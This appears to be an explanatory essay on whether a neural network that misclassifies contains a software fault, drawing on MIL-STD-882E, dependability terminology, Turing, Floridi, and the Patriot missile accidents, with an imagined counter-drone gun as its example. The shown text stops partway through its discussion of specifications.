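# Does a Misclassifying Neural Network Contain a Software Fault?

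## What does system safety assume about how software causes harm?

System safety is the branch of engineering concerned with preventing accidents. Its practitioners work out how a system could accidentally kill, injure or destroy. They then remove those dangers, or reduce them until a responsible official accepts the remaining risk. In the US military, they follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard also known as MIL-STD-882E. It covers hardware and software from design to disposal.

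The edition of MIL-STD-882 in force is revision E of May 2012 with Change 1 of 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists it as the most current, and *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) shows that the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test center, still used it in May 2026. Revision F was only a plan awaiting approval when DeLuca and Vega described it in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the alterations in Change 1, which concern civilian harm and minor wording. None of them are in the part on software.

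A neural network is software that computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic using many stored numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights from examples in a process called training. Many networks are classifiers, which take an input such as an image and return a label. A classifier can return a wrong label, a misclassification, while its code runs exactly as the programmers wrote it. Safety engineers then have to decide whether the software contains a fault, because MIL-STD-882E directs them to find and address whatever in the software contributes to a hazard.

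An imaginary gun defends an airfield against small drones. A camera follows each flying object, a network labels the object "drone" or "aircraft", and the fire-control computer shoots at drones. The network labels a light aircraft with two people aboard "drone", and the gun fires at it. Military systems already use machine learning for similar tasks. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes G-BOSS, a ground surveillance system whose models detect people and vehicles in video. G-BOSS only watches and reports, whereas the imaginary gun acts on the label.

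### Hazard, mishap, causal factor and risk

The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event or series of events that unintentionally kills, injures or sickens people, causes damage to or loss of property or equipment, or harms the environment. Shooting down the light aircraft is a mishap because nobody meant to kill the people in it. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. It exists before anything has gone wrong. The gun's potential to treat a crewed aircraft as a target is a hazard even when the sky is empty.

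The standard defines a causal factor as one or more "mechanisms that trigger the hazard" and so may bring about a mishap. A cracked bracket, a short circuit, a tired operator and a bad line of code could all qualify, and the definition does not require the mechanism to be something broken. For the gun, the causal factor could be the wrong label or whatever in the network or its training led to that label, and the definition alone does not settle which.

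The choice matters in practice because analysts attach remedies to causes. Under the local rules of the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a hazard analysis must identify every cause of a hazard and treat each separately, unless the causes are controlled by the same measures and have the same probability level. According to the same rules, a measure aimed at a cause generally makes the mishap less probable, while one aimed at the effect generally makes it less severe. An analyst who names the wrong cause will therefore tend to credit the wrong measure with lowering the probability.

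Risk combines the severity of a mishap with the probability that it will occur. The Department of Defense rates severity as Catastrophic, Critical, Marginal or Negligible. A Catastrophic mishap involves death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of $10 million or more. Probability has six levels, which run from Frequent to Improbable and end with Eliminated, for hazards that designers have removed. A matrix assigns each combination of severity and probability a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

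The procedure is easy to follow for a mechanical part. Suppose the motor that turns the gun can run out of control and swing the barrel toward the ground crew, and long records from similar mounts suggest this causes one fatal accident in 20,000 firings. That rate is in the Remote band on the example scale in the standard's appendix, which covers rates between one in a thousand and one in a million. A fatal accident is Catastrophic, and a Catastrophic accident with a Remote probability is a Serious risk. If a better motor brings the rate below one in a million, the probability becomes Improbable and the risk falls to Medium.

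### Why software has its own procedure

The motor's figure came from the history of other motors, but section 4.4 of the standard abandons that method for software. It calls the probability of failure of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and says that historical data cannot supply it. This is because software is generally specific to one application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. A motor is one of thousands of its type and wears out in ways that a test bench can measure, whereas a program is often the only one of its kind and does not wear out.

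The standard keeps severity and adds the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. Together they determine how much analysis and testing the software must undergo. This required effort replaces the failure rate used for the motor, but only partly. Section 4.4 rules out relying *solely* on severity and probability, and the mishap still goes in the ordinary risk matrix once the software work has produced its evidence.

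The procedure begins with a functional hazard analysis, in which engineers list the system's functions and identify those that matter to safety. They place each software function in one of five control categories. They then combine the category with the severity of the possible mishap to get the software criticality index, which runs from 1 (most demanding) to 5.

| Control category | Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
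|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another party must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
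| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, although avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator's action | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which the Department of Defense defines as the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for sufficient confidence that a function will perform as required. At index 1, a program must analyze requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety-specific testing. Index 2 drops code analysis, and index 3 also drops design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of these tasks. A program that leaves required tasks undone must record a default level of risk and refer the matter to its manager.

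If the counter-drone gun fires with no possibility of intervention, its labeling function belongs in control category 1. The possible mishap would kill people, so its severity is Catastrophic. Together, these ratings give a criticality index of 1, which requires the full set of analyses, including analysis of the code.

Changing how the gun is set up can change the function's category and index, even though the network keeps the same weights and makes the same misclassifications. If a soldier watches the screen and has time to stop the shot through an independent cut-off, the function moves to category 2, but the index stays at 1 because the severity is Catastrophic. The function falls in category 3 if the gun cannot fire until a soldier completes the command and several independent safeguards, such as a check for the aircraft's radio transponder, protect against each hazardous condition.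 The index then becomes 2, so the program no longer has to analyze the code.

The index therefore gives no information about how often the network is wrong. The drafters say explicitly that their matrix does not assess risk, and that a low number calls for more resources, whereas in the matrix for hardware it might rule out the design. The program gains confidence from the prescribed effort, but the value of that confidence depends on whether the effort can uncover what makes the software dangerous.

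### The findable defect

Under Section 4.4, hazard analysis should "identify and mitigate the exact software contributors to hazards and mishaps", while the level-of-rigor tasks should raise confidence that the software will perform as specified and reduce the number of contributors that may exist. The word "exact" suggests that a contributor is something an engineer can locate and change.

In a non-binding appendix, the Department of Defense advises engineers to map every safety-significant function to the code module that implements it. It also advises them to identify the specific software mistakes that contribute to hazards, at the level of the module and the function. The suggested tasks include code walkthroughs, independent code reviews, out-of-bounds tests and regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. The appendix also grades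 the risk from software by what a design or implementation defect could lead to.

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' manual for carrying out these rules, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), takes the same approach. It sets two objectives for software safety engineering, which are to write requirements that target and mitigate the software "causes" of hazards and to apply enough rigor to inspire confidence. Its code-level analysis starts with choosing which functionality to examine, then which modules. In a later task, safety staff monitor the defects found in testing and the corrective actions that follow.

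These instructions make most sense on the assumption that software causes harm through identifiable defects, which disciplined people can find and remove. This assumption is an inference from the wording. The standard does not state it, and some passages fit it poorly. The drafters expect rigor to reduce the number of contributors, which implies that some may remain. They define a safety-critical function as one whose failure to operate "or incorrect operation" would directly result in a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, and a network that labels a light aircraft "drone" operates incorrectly whether or not it contains a defect. The kinds of software misbehavior listed in the appendix include a function that does not respond appropriately to system stimuli, a description that fits the gun's misclassification.

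A more cautious reading is that engineers should find what they can and treat the rest as risk, which is probably closer to how experienced practitioners work. This reading still assumes that more analysis of requirements, design and code leaves fewer dangerous contributors behind. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary programs, but applying it to a trained network requires an argument that the 2012 text doesn't contain.

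Green, a Navy safety engineer giving his own views, told a 2023 conference that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on artificial intelligence or machine learning. He quoted the cover letter to a January 2021 draft revision of the standard, which attributed the problem to "the premise of deterministic software" in earlier hazard analyses. A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state.

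That diagnosis does not quite fit the gun. Once engineers have finished training the network and frozen its weights, it is deterministic too, apart from tiny differences in arithmetic between processors. It will label the same picture of the light aircraft "drone" every time. The expectation in doubt here is that engineers can find a contributor by analyzing the software.

### How a classifier gets its behavior

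A network that labels images starts as a formula whose numbers, called weights, have not yet been set. The computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, and a picture of 100 by 100 pixels in three colors has 30,000 of them. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and typically sets any negative sum to zero. The next layer does the same to the results with its own weights, and so on. The last layer produces two scores, one for each label. A final step converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, such as 0.8 for "drone" and 0.2 for "aircraft", and the network outputs the label with the larger share.

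At first the weights are random and the labels worthless. Training improves them by trial and correction. Engineers assemble many images and attach the right label to each. The training program runs an image through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the right label. A common choice is

L = −ln(p),

where p is the share that the network gave to the right label. If the image shows an aircraft and "aircraft" received 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it received 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. Calculus then yields, for every weight w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

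new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w),

where η is a step size that the engineers choose. In practice the program averages the loss over a batch of images before each step, and it repeats the step many thousands of times. Afterward the engineers freeze the weights and count the misclassifications on images that they kept out of training.

People choose the images, the labels, the arrangement of layers, the loss function and when to stop, but the training process sets the final values of the weights. Nobody writes a rule for telling a wing from a rotor. The network separates aircraft from drones using whatever lowered the average loss on the training images.

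A conventional program for the same job might contain a line that labels an object "drone" if its wingspan is below two meters and its speed is below 40 meters per second. A reviewer can compare that line with the requirement. If the programmer typed "above" instead of "below", the mistake is in one place, and the reviewer can predict how correcting it will change the program's behavior.

A reviewer can learn far less from the network's code. Its instructions load an image, multiply, add and report the larger share. They are the same whether the weights are random, well trained, or trained on cats and dogs. Reading every line can show that the multiplication is right, but not how the network will label a light aircraft at dusk. That depends on the weights, a file of perhaps several million numbers in which no single number corresponds to a requirement.

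Code review is still of some use. A programmer may have swapped the names of the two labels, reversed the order of the color channels, or scaled images differently for training and for use. Each of these mistakes would produce wrong labels, and each is an ordinary defect that a careful reader can find. The case is harder when the gun's code passes review and its network still labels the light aircraft "drone".

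The definition of software in MIL-STD-882E appears to cover a neural network's weights, although it does not mention neural networks. It describes software as a combination of "computer instructions and computer data" that enable a computer to perform computational or control functions. Weights are stored numbers, and the network could not label anything without them. An engineer on the gun program could therefore hardly argue that the level-of-rigor tasks apply only to the instructions.

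It is unclear what those tasks would require for the weights, because the list at index 1 covers requirements, architecture, design and code but has no separate entry for data. An analyst could treat the weights as part of the design or as code, and the training images as requirements, but nothing in the text favors any of these choices. Green reports that Bruce Nagy of the Naval Air Warfare Center tried to fill this gap by proposing fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI functions. The tasks keep the 2012 framework but give it new content across five stages, which are requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing.

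Green also includes a list of causal factors for machine-learning systems from Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School. Several are mistakes or omissions during development, such as mislabeling training data, leaving out rare situations, or training the model toward the wrong objective. Others come from outside, such as deception by an adversary. One entry is "Inaccuracy in the algorithm model (prediction error)". If an engineer wrote that in the gun's hazard record as the cause, it would add almost nothing to the observation that the network called an aircraft a drone.

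## What makes something a fault rather than an error or a failure?

The phrase "prediction error" blurs cause and effect. Engineers who work on dependable computing separate them with the words fault, error and failure. Many of them use the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). Software glossaries define the same words differently, and the choice of definition affects whether a network can contain a fault that nobody can locate.

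### From fault to error to failure

Avižienis and colleagues treat a computer as a system that delivers a service to its users, who may be people or other systems. The system's state includes its computations, stored information and physical condition. Users perceive only part of that state.

A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

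Suppose a programmer working on the counter-drone gun wrote a line of code that reverses the order of the color channels, so that the network receives red values in place of blue ones. That line is a fault. It lies dormant while the camera records only gray objects, because gray contains equal amounts of each color. When an orange aircraft flies past, the fault becomes active and puts wrong numbers into the computer's memory, which are an error. They pass through the network's layers and produce more wrong numbers, until the score for "drone" exceeds the score for "aircraft". The labeling component fails when the network returns "drone".

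The chain then repeats one level up. For the fire-control computer, the wrong label is an external fault. It causes an error, a crewed aircraft on the list of targets, and if the gun fires at that aircraft, the whole weapon fails. An engineer studying the network would therefore call the misclassification a failure, while one studying the fire-control computer would call it a fault.

The chain can also break, for example if a transponder check removes the aircraft from the list before the error reaches the gun. Brian Randell, who helped write the 2004 definitions, likewise said in his talk *Facing Up to Faults* (Randell, 2004) that errors do not necessarily lead to failures, and that a component's failure is not necessarily a fault to the system around it.

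Suppose the color channels are in the right order, the code has passed review, and the network still labels the light aircraft "drone". The labeling component has failed if correct service means returning "aircraft" for that picture, which is open to dispute. The error is harder to identify than it was with the reversed channels, where an engineer could compare the numbers in memory with what they should have been. Nobody has specified what the intermediate values in a trained network should be. Only the final scores can be compared with a right answer, so the engineer can recognize the error only near the output and has little to trace back toward a fault.

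Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault arises in development or in use, inside or outside the system, and by accident or by intent. They consider 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely and sort these into three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults in hardware, and interaction faults, which come from outside the system during use.

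A gap in the gun's training images would be a development fault, whether it came from a slip or a deliberate decision. Avižienis and colleagues count deliberate decisions that turn out badly as faults. They note that these are often compromises made to save money or preserve performance, and that people often recognize them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. If the gun's engineers skipped a costly flight trial at dusk and the network later mislabeled an aircraft at dusk, their decision would fit this description.

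Under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, an engineer who treats the poor light at dusk as a fault must also suppose a fault inside the gun. The light would be an external fault, a category that includes noisy inputs. An external fault can harm a system only if the system already has a vulnerability, which they define as an internal fault that lets the external one do damage.

### Must an engineer be able to point to the fault?

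Software engineers often define a fault as a flaw in the product. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) summarizes the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017, an international vocabulary for systems and software engineering.

| Term | Avižienis and colleagues | ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, as Khlaaf summarizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The part of a system's state that may lead to a failure | An erroneous state of the system, or a human action that produces an incorrect result |
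| Fault | The adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error | The manifestation of an error in a software system |
| Failure | The event in which delivered service departs from correct service | The end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits |

The software and dependability vocabularies can put errors and faults in a different order. In the software vocabulary, a person may make an error that leaves a fault in the software, and the fault may produce a failure when the program encounters it. In the dependability vocabulary, the fault comes first, and the error is the wrong state that follows.

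The older *IEEE Standard Glossary of Software Engineering Terminology* (1990) is more specific, defining a fault in a program as "an incorrect step, process, or data definition". A fault in this sense is a static defect, present in the program before anyone runs it. The reversed color channels easily fit this definition.

The word "hypothesized" in the dependability definition allows much more. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (2001), Avižienis, Laprie and Randell explain that they chose it because anyone looking for causes can keep asking why, for instance why programmers make mistakes or circuits break. "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion", they write, and where to stop depends on who is asking, so a developer and a semiconductor physicist may name different causes for the same error.

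On the gun program, a maintenance technician might stop tracing causes at the weights file, because the technician can replace it. A developer might stop at the missing dusk images, and a manager at the budget that ruled out the flight trial. Any of these could count as the fault in the dependability vocabulary, even if nobody has found a particular bad weight.

The 1990 glossary makes it harder to argue that the weights contain a fault. A weight can be an incorrect "data definition" only if there is a correct value it should have had, and training does not supply one. Many different sets of weights can give almost the same labels, and a weight that contributes to the wrong label for the light aircraft may contribute to the right labels for thousands of other pictures. If a fault must also result from a human error, an engineer has to find somebody who made a mistake.

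The broad definition also has a weakness. Suppose everyone agrees that labeling the light aircraft "drone" was a failure. In the dependability vocabulary, faults cause errors, which cause failures, so there must be a fault somewhere. An engineer can reach that conclusion from the definitions alone, without examining the system or finding anything to repair.

In Avižienis, Laprie and Randell's account of fault handling, diagnosis means recording the cause of an error by both location and type. An engineer may therefore suppose that a fault exists before finding it, but has to find it to treat it. MIL-STD-882E's instruction to identify the "exact software contributors" to hazards also requires locating the fault. *What is a fault?*, by Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, starts from the same "adjudged or hypothesized" wording and proposes a more formal definition for software products.

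The vocabularies also differ over what counts as a failure. Avižienis and colleagues judge a service against the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than against the written description of that function. Software can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, in which case the fault is an omission or mistake in the specification. They accept that this makes some failures "subjective and disputable", because people may recognize them only from their consequences. The phrase "within specified limits" in the software vocabulary leaves less room for such judgments.

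The narrower reading can affect who gets the blame for an accident, because software that meets every technical requirement can still fail the people who have to use it. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, recounts that the Navy first blamed the crew and reported that the software had performed flawlessly, but that later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software.

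### Turing's errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes by distinguishing two kinds of error, using the word in its everyday sense. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine produces a false statement, which it can do only if someone has attached a meaning to its output.

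Turing thought the objection confused errors of functioning with errors of conclusion. An abstract machine exists only as mathematics, so it has no parts to break and cannot have an error of functioning. It can easily have an error of conclusion, for example if it does nothing but type "0 = 1" over and over. He also imagined a machine that drew conclusions by scientific induction, which means inferring general rules from particular cases, and wrote: "We must expect such a method to lead occasionally to erroneous results."

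Turing's distinction extends easily to image classifiers, though he was not writing about them. Training is a form of induction, since it derives a general way of labeling from a limited set of labeled pictures. If a damaged memory chip changed one of the weights in the gun's network, and this changed the label, that would be an error of functioning. It is an error of conclusion if the network labels the light aircraft a drone with its weights intact. Turing's remark suggests that engineers should expect some errors of conclusion however well the machine works.

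The distinction is less useful for finding causes. A program with reversed color channels also runs as its instructions direct, so its wrong labels are errors of conclusion too. Turing's category therefore includes both programming mistakes, which a reviewer could have caught, and mistaken inductions, which may occur without any programming mistake. An engineer can't determine which of these happened just from knowing that the hardware worked.

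### Can software malfunction at all?

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that a copy of a program cannot malfunction, and that what people call software malfunctions are mistakes in design. They begin with dysfunction in ordinary artifacts, where an individual item performs its function less reliably or effectively than one can justifiably expect of items of its type. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth will usually start the car, but less often than other motors of the same model.

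Copies of a program do not differ in this way. If the hardware works, each copy carries out the same instructions with the same results, so no copy can be worse than the others. Floridi and colleagues imagine a programmer who means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them. They judge each copy against addition, because that is the function its design has fixed, and each copy adds perfectly, so only the designer made a mistake. If a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, caused the error, they blame the compiler, which is software with its own designers.

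Floridi and colleagues also consider artifacts that do their job but cause avoidable harm as a side effect, such as a camera that takes good pictures but overheats, and call this misfunction. In 2008 an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file name that the operating system needed for starting up, and thousands of computers would not start. Since every copy of the update had the same flaw, there was no normal copy to compare it with. Floridi and colleagues allow that a whole software product can misfunction in a loose sense, if a comparable product does the same job without the side effect. Even then, they attribute the problem to design and specification.

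Their examples are conventional programs, including word processors and a short routine for computing factorials, so applying the argument to a trained network is an inference. Part of it carries over well. Every copy of the gun's frozen network will label the same picture "drone", so no copy is worse than its type. The network cannot be wrong when judged against the function its weights compute.

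Another of their examples complicates this. They say that a working anti-aircraft missile can miss its target, but that a missile that *cannot* hit its target is dysfunctional. The gun's network can label aircraft in general, but it cannot label this particular picture correctly while its weights stay frozen. It resembles the working missile if its function is to label aircraft, but the dysfunctional one if its function is to label the aircraft in this picture. Floridi and colleagues would say that which comparison is right depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the level of detail at which someone chooses to describe the artifact.

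The claim that the remaining trouble is a design error is harder to carry over. Floridi and colleagues divide software development into steps and look for the one that went wrong. The middle column of this table lists their steps for the factorial program, and the right-hand column shows the same steps for the gun.

| Step | Factorial program | The gun's network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Obtain the factorial of an integer | Tell drones from aircraft |
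| Function | Integers to integers | Pictures to labels |
| Algorithm design | Return 1 for an input of 0; otherwise multiply the input by the factorial of the number below it | People choose the layers, images and loss; training sets the weights |
| Programming | A few commands in the language C | Code that multiplies, adds and reports the larger share |
| Physical implementation | A computer with enough memory | The gun's processor |

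If the factorial program adds where it should multiply, the mistake is in the algorithm design. The gun's network has no written rule to check at that step. An engineer can still say that the designers chose the wrong images or should not have used a network at all, and sometimes the evidence will show that this is right. But if the only evidence is that the network mislabeled an aircraft, calling the cause a "design error" only repeats that the design did not prevent the misclassification.

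de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument even for conventional software. They find two assumptions in it. One, which they call complete control, is that engineers determine everything a machine does through the software they write. The other, self-containedness, is that the software is a complete unit whose behavior does not depend on anything outside it. They reply that modern software is too complex for any technique to reliably locate every fault in it, and that many people and processes are involved in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error.

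Floridi and colleagues could answer the point about complete control by saying that a design error nobody can find is still a design error, just as an unsolved murder is still a murder. The difficulty of finding faults may excuse the engineer, but it doesn't change what caused the trouble. This answer works less well for a trained network, because its engineers lack control over its behavior as well as knowledge of where the faults are.

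The gun also provides a small counterexample to self-containedness. Suppose the network's shares for one picture are almost equal, at 0.5000001 for "aircraft" and 0.4999999 for "drone". Two processors that round numbers slightly differently could return different labels from identical weights, and one label would be wrong. Floridi and colleagues could attribute the difference to the hardware, but neither processor is broken. This example weakens the claim that all copies behave alike, but it does not explain most misclassifications, which are not such near ties.

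A summary of the paper, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), adds that questions of what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it "generally do not have a single, clear answer". This is close to the dependability view that the cause depends on who is asking. An engineer can accept both that view and Floridi and colleagues' conclusion, because software that cannot malfunction can still contain a fault. What they call a design error is a development fault in the dependability vocabulary.

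### Two Patriot accidents

Two accidents with the Patriot, an American air-defense missile system, show how much the location of a fault can matter. On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports the US General Accounting Office's investigation of the software.

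After detecting a missile, the Patriot's computer predicted where it would be a moment later and searched only that region, called the range gate. The prediction needed an accurate time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers had to cut it short:

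stored value = 838,860 ÷ 2²³ ≈ 0.0999999046

loss per tick ≈ 0.1 − 0.0999999046 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

number of ticks = 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000

total loss ≈ 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time. The General Accounting Office calculated that the range gate had shifted by 687 meters, so the radar searched the wrong area. It estimated that the shift was large enough for the radar to lose a target after about 20 hours of continuous running.

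The dependability vocabulary fits this case well. The shortened number was a fault, the drifting time was an error, and the missed interception was a failure. Avižienis and colleagues list the accumulation of round-off errors among the ways software with development faults can degrade as it runs. An engineer can identify the conversion, calculate its effect for any number of hours, and check that a correction removes it.

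Investigators still had some choice about what to call the fault. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that the loss would largely have canceled out if the program had used the same conversion everywhere, because it subtracted one time from another. Programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion but had not used it everywhere it was needed. *Machine Failing* points to the gap between the Army's users and the contractor's programmers. Specialists knew about the problem and had already written a patch, but did not give it priority because they discounted the possibility that operators would run the computer for so long without a restart. An investigator could name the shortened number, the missed conversions or the assumption about operators as the fault. Anyone can check the first two by reading the code.

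In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq War, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The Patriot recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to its electronic identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended toward its base. The inquiry considered that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It named them as one of several contributory factors. Others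 included the rules for opening fire, the Patriot crew's training and the aircraft's identification equipment.

In the inquiry's account, the computer applied its criteria and the aircraft satisfied them, which does not require a coding mistake like the one at Dhahran. In Turing's terms this was an error of conclusion. Floridi and colleagues would presumably call it a design error, and under Avižienis and colleagues' definitions the breadth of the criteria was a development fault. These labels are inferences, but the accident shows that software could misclassify an aircraft without a coding mistake before anyone used a trained network for such a task. *Machine Failing* also traces the Patriot shootings of 2003 to the stage at which developers set the software's requirements.

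There was also a reason for the broad criteria. An anti-radiation missile attacks the radar, so a battery that fails to recognize one may be destroyed. Tighter criteria would have protected more friendly aircraft at the risk of missing an unfamiliar missile. The inquiry judged the criteria against the threat in Iraq, but they covered missiles from around the world. Calling their breadth a fault was therefore a judgment about what the system should have done in that war.

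Even so, the inquiry could read the criteria, which people had written in terms such as flight profile. An engineer could therefore see why a descending Tornado met them and predict which other aircraft narrower criteria would exclude. If the gun's network labels a light aircraft "drone", its engineers have no such criteria to read.

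## Is there a specification that a misclassification violates?

Software engineers usually judge a program by comparing its output with its specification, the statement of what it must do. Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this in his textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) with a function that returns the day after a given date. If it returns the wrong day for a single valid date, it has a bug, even if it gets 99% of dates right. Its developers may decide the bug isn't worth fixing, but they still call it a bug. It is much harder to say what the output of the gun's network should be compared with.

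### Why nobody writes the rule

Suppose the engineers try to specify which pictures show an aircraft. They might start with "an object with wings, a fuselage and a tail", which requires them to specify which arrangements of the network's 30,000 input numbers depict a wing. A wing seen from the front is a line a few pixels thick. At dusk the whole aircraft may be a dark smudge, and many drones have wings too. Every exception needs another rule about pixels, and a complete set of rules would already be a program that tells aircraft from drones. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, where they write that specifying the right answer for every input is no easier than programming the solution.

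People can recognize an aircraft in most of these pictures without knowing the rule they use, so engineers collect labeled examples and train a network on them. Kästner says engineers turn to machine learning precisely because they have no such specification. More careful documentation would not have produced one. Four things could take the place of a specification: the concept people have in mind, a labeled test set, a required rate of correct answers, and partial properties such as stability under small changes to the image.

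### The concept people have in mind

The gun's buyers want the network to label aircraft "aircraft" and drones "drone". If that wish is the specification, every misclassification violates it, and anyone who knows what flew past can tell whether a particular label was wrong. Avižienis and colleagues use a similar standard, judging a service by what people intend it to do.

The concept is clear for a light aircraft with two people aboard but less clear for a full-sized airplane flown by remote control. It also gives engineers no way to check the network on pictures that nobody has looked at. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* proposes building widely accepted benchmarks for hard-to-specify concepts such as "pedestrian", which engineers could use to find gaps in a dataset or model. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and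 colleagues, 2025) suggests using causal models to turn expert knowledge into requirements for data and models. For the gun, such a model might record that a low sun reduces contrast and that low contrast hides wings, so the training data should include backlit aircraft. Both proposals could help engineers choose better data, but neither produces a rule that determines the correct label for every picture.

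### Test data as requirements

Engineers commonly take their test images from the same collection as their training images. If the collection has no pictures taken at dusk, the test can't reveal that gap in the training images.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes treating test data as the requirements specification. Developers and their client would agree at the start on the conditions the test data must represent, the share of each condition, and the performance required in each. Developers would then build the training data to reach that performance, so the training data would become part of the design specification. Kuwajima and colleagues consider this indirect approach necessary because engineers cannot specify the weights in advance.

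They illustrate the idea with a classifier for automated driving that tells pedestrians from vehicles:

| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians it must label correctly | Vehicles it must label correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

Separate figures for each condition stop good results in one from hiding bad results in another. If the same shares apply to pedestrians, the table allows the classifier to mislabel 12% of them overall:

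0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15% = 12%

A network that mislabels 5% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night has an overall error rate of 11% if 40% of the pedestrians appear at night. It would meet a single overall limit of 12% but violate a separate night-time limit set below 20%.

This scheme would also help the gun's engineers locate a development fault. If the test specification omitted dusk, the requirements were incomplete. If it included dusk but the training data contained few dusk pictures, the design was inadequate. But if both covered dusk well and the network mislabels no more aircraft than the specification allows, the engineers can't use either one to explain why it mislabeled this aircraft.

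A test set can't be the whole specification, though. A program that stored the test pictures with their labels would get a perfect score and be useless on the airfield. Engineers care about the test set as a sample of the pictures the network will have to classify later. The labels may also be wrong. Geng and colleagues show a handwritten digit that is labeled 7 in its dataset but looks like a 1.

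### A required rate

Suppose the contract for the gun allows the network to label at most 1% of aircraft "drone". In a trial, 10,000 aircraft fly past and the network mislabels 80 of them, or 0.8%. The table compares this requirement with two others the contract might have contained.

| Requirement | Result of the trial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Label no more than 1% of aircraft "drone" | 80 of 10,000 (0.8%) | Met |
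| Never label an aircraft "drone" | 80 wrong labels | Broken 80 times |
| Label no more than 1% of aircraft "drone" in daylight, and no more than 1% at dusk | 35 of 9,000 in daylight (0.4%) and 45 of 1,000 at dusk (4.5%) | Met in daylight, broken at dusk |

The weights and the 80 mislabeled pictures are the same in every row, but the verdict "fault" changes with the wording of the contract. An engineer who defines failure by specified limits has no failure to explain under the first requirement, and so no fault to look for, but has 80 failures to explain under the second.

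The network violates the third requirement at dusk, because the contract allowed 10 wrong labels and the network produced 45. No particular 35 of those labels are the excess ones. The requirement sets a rate for a whole population of pictures, so a single misclassification cannot violate it.

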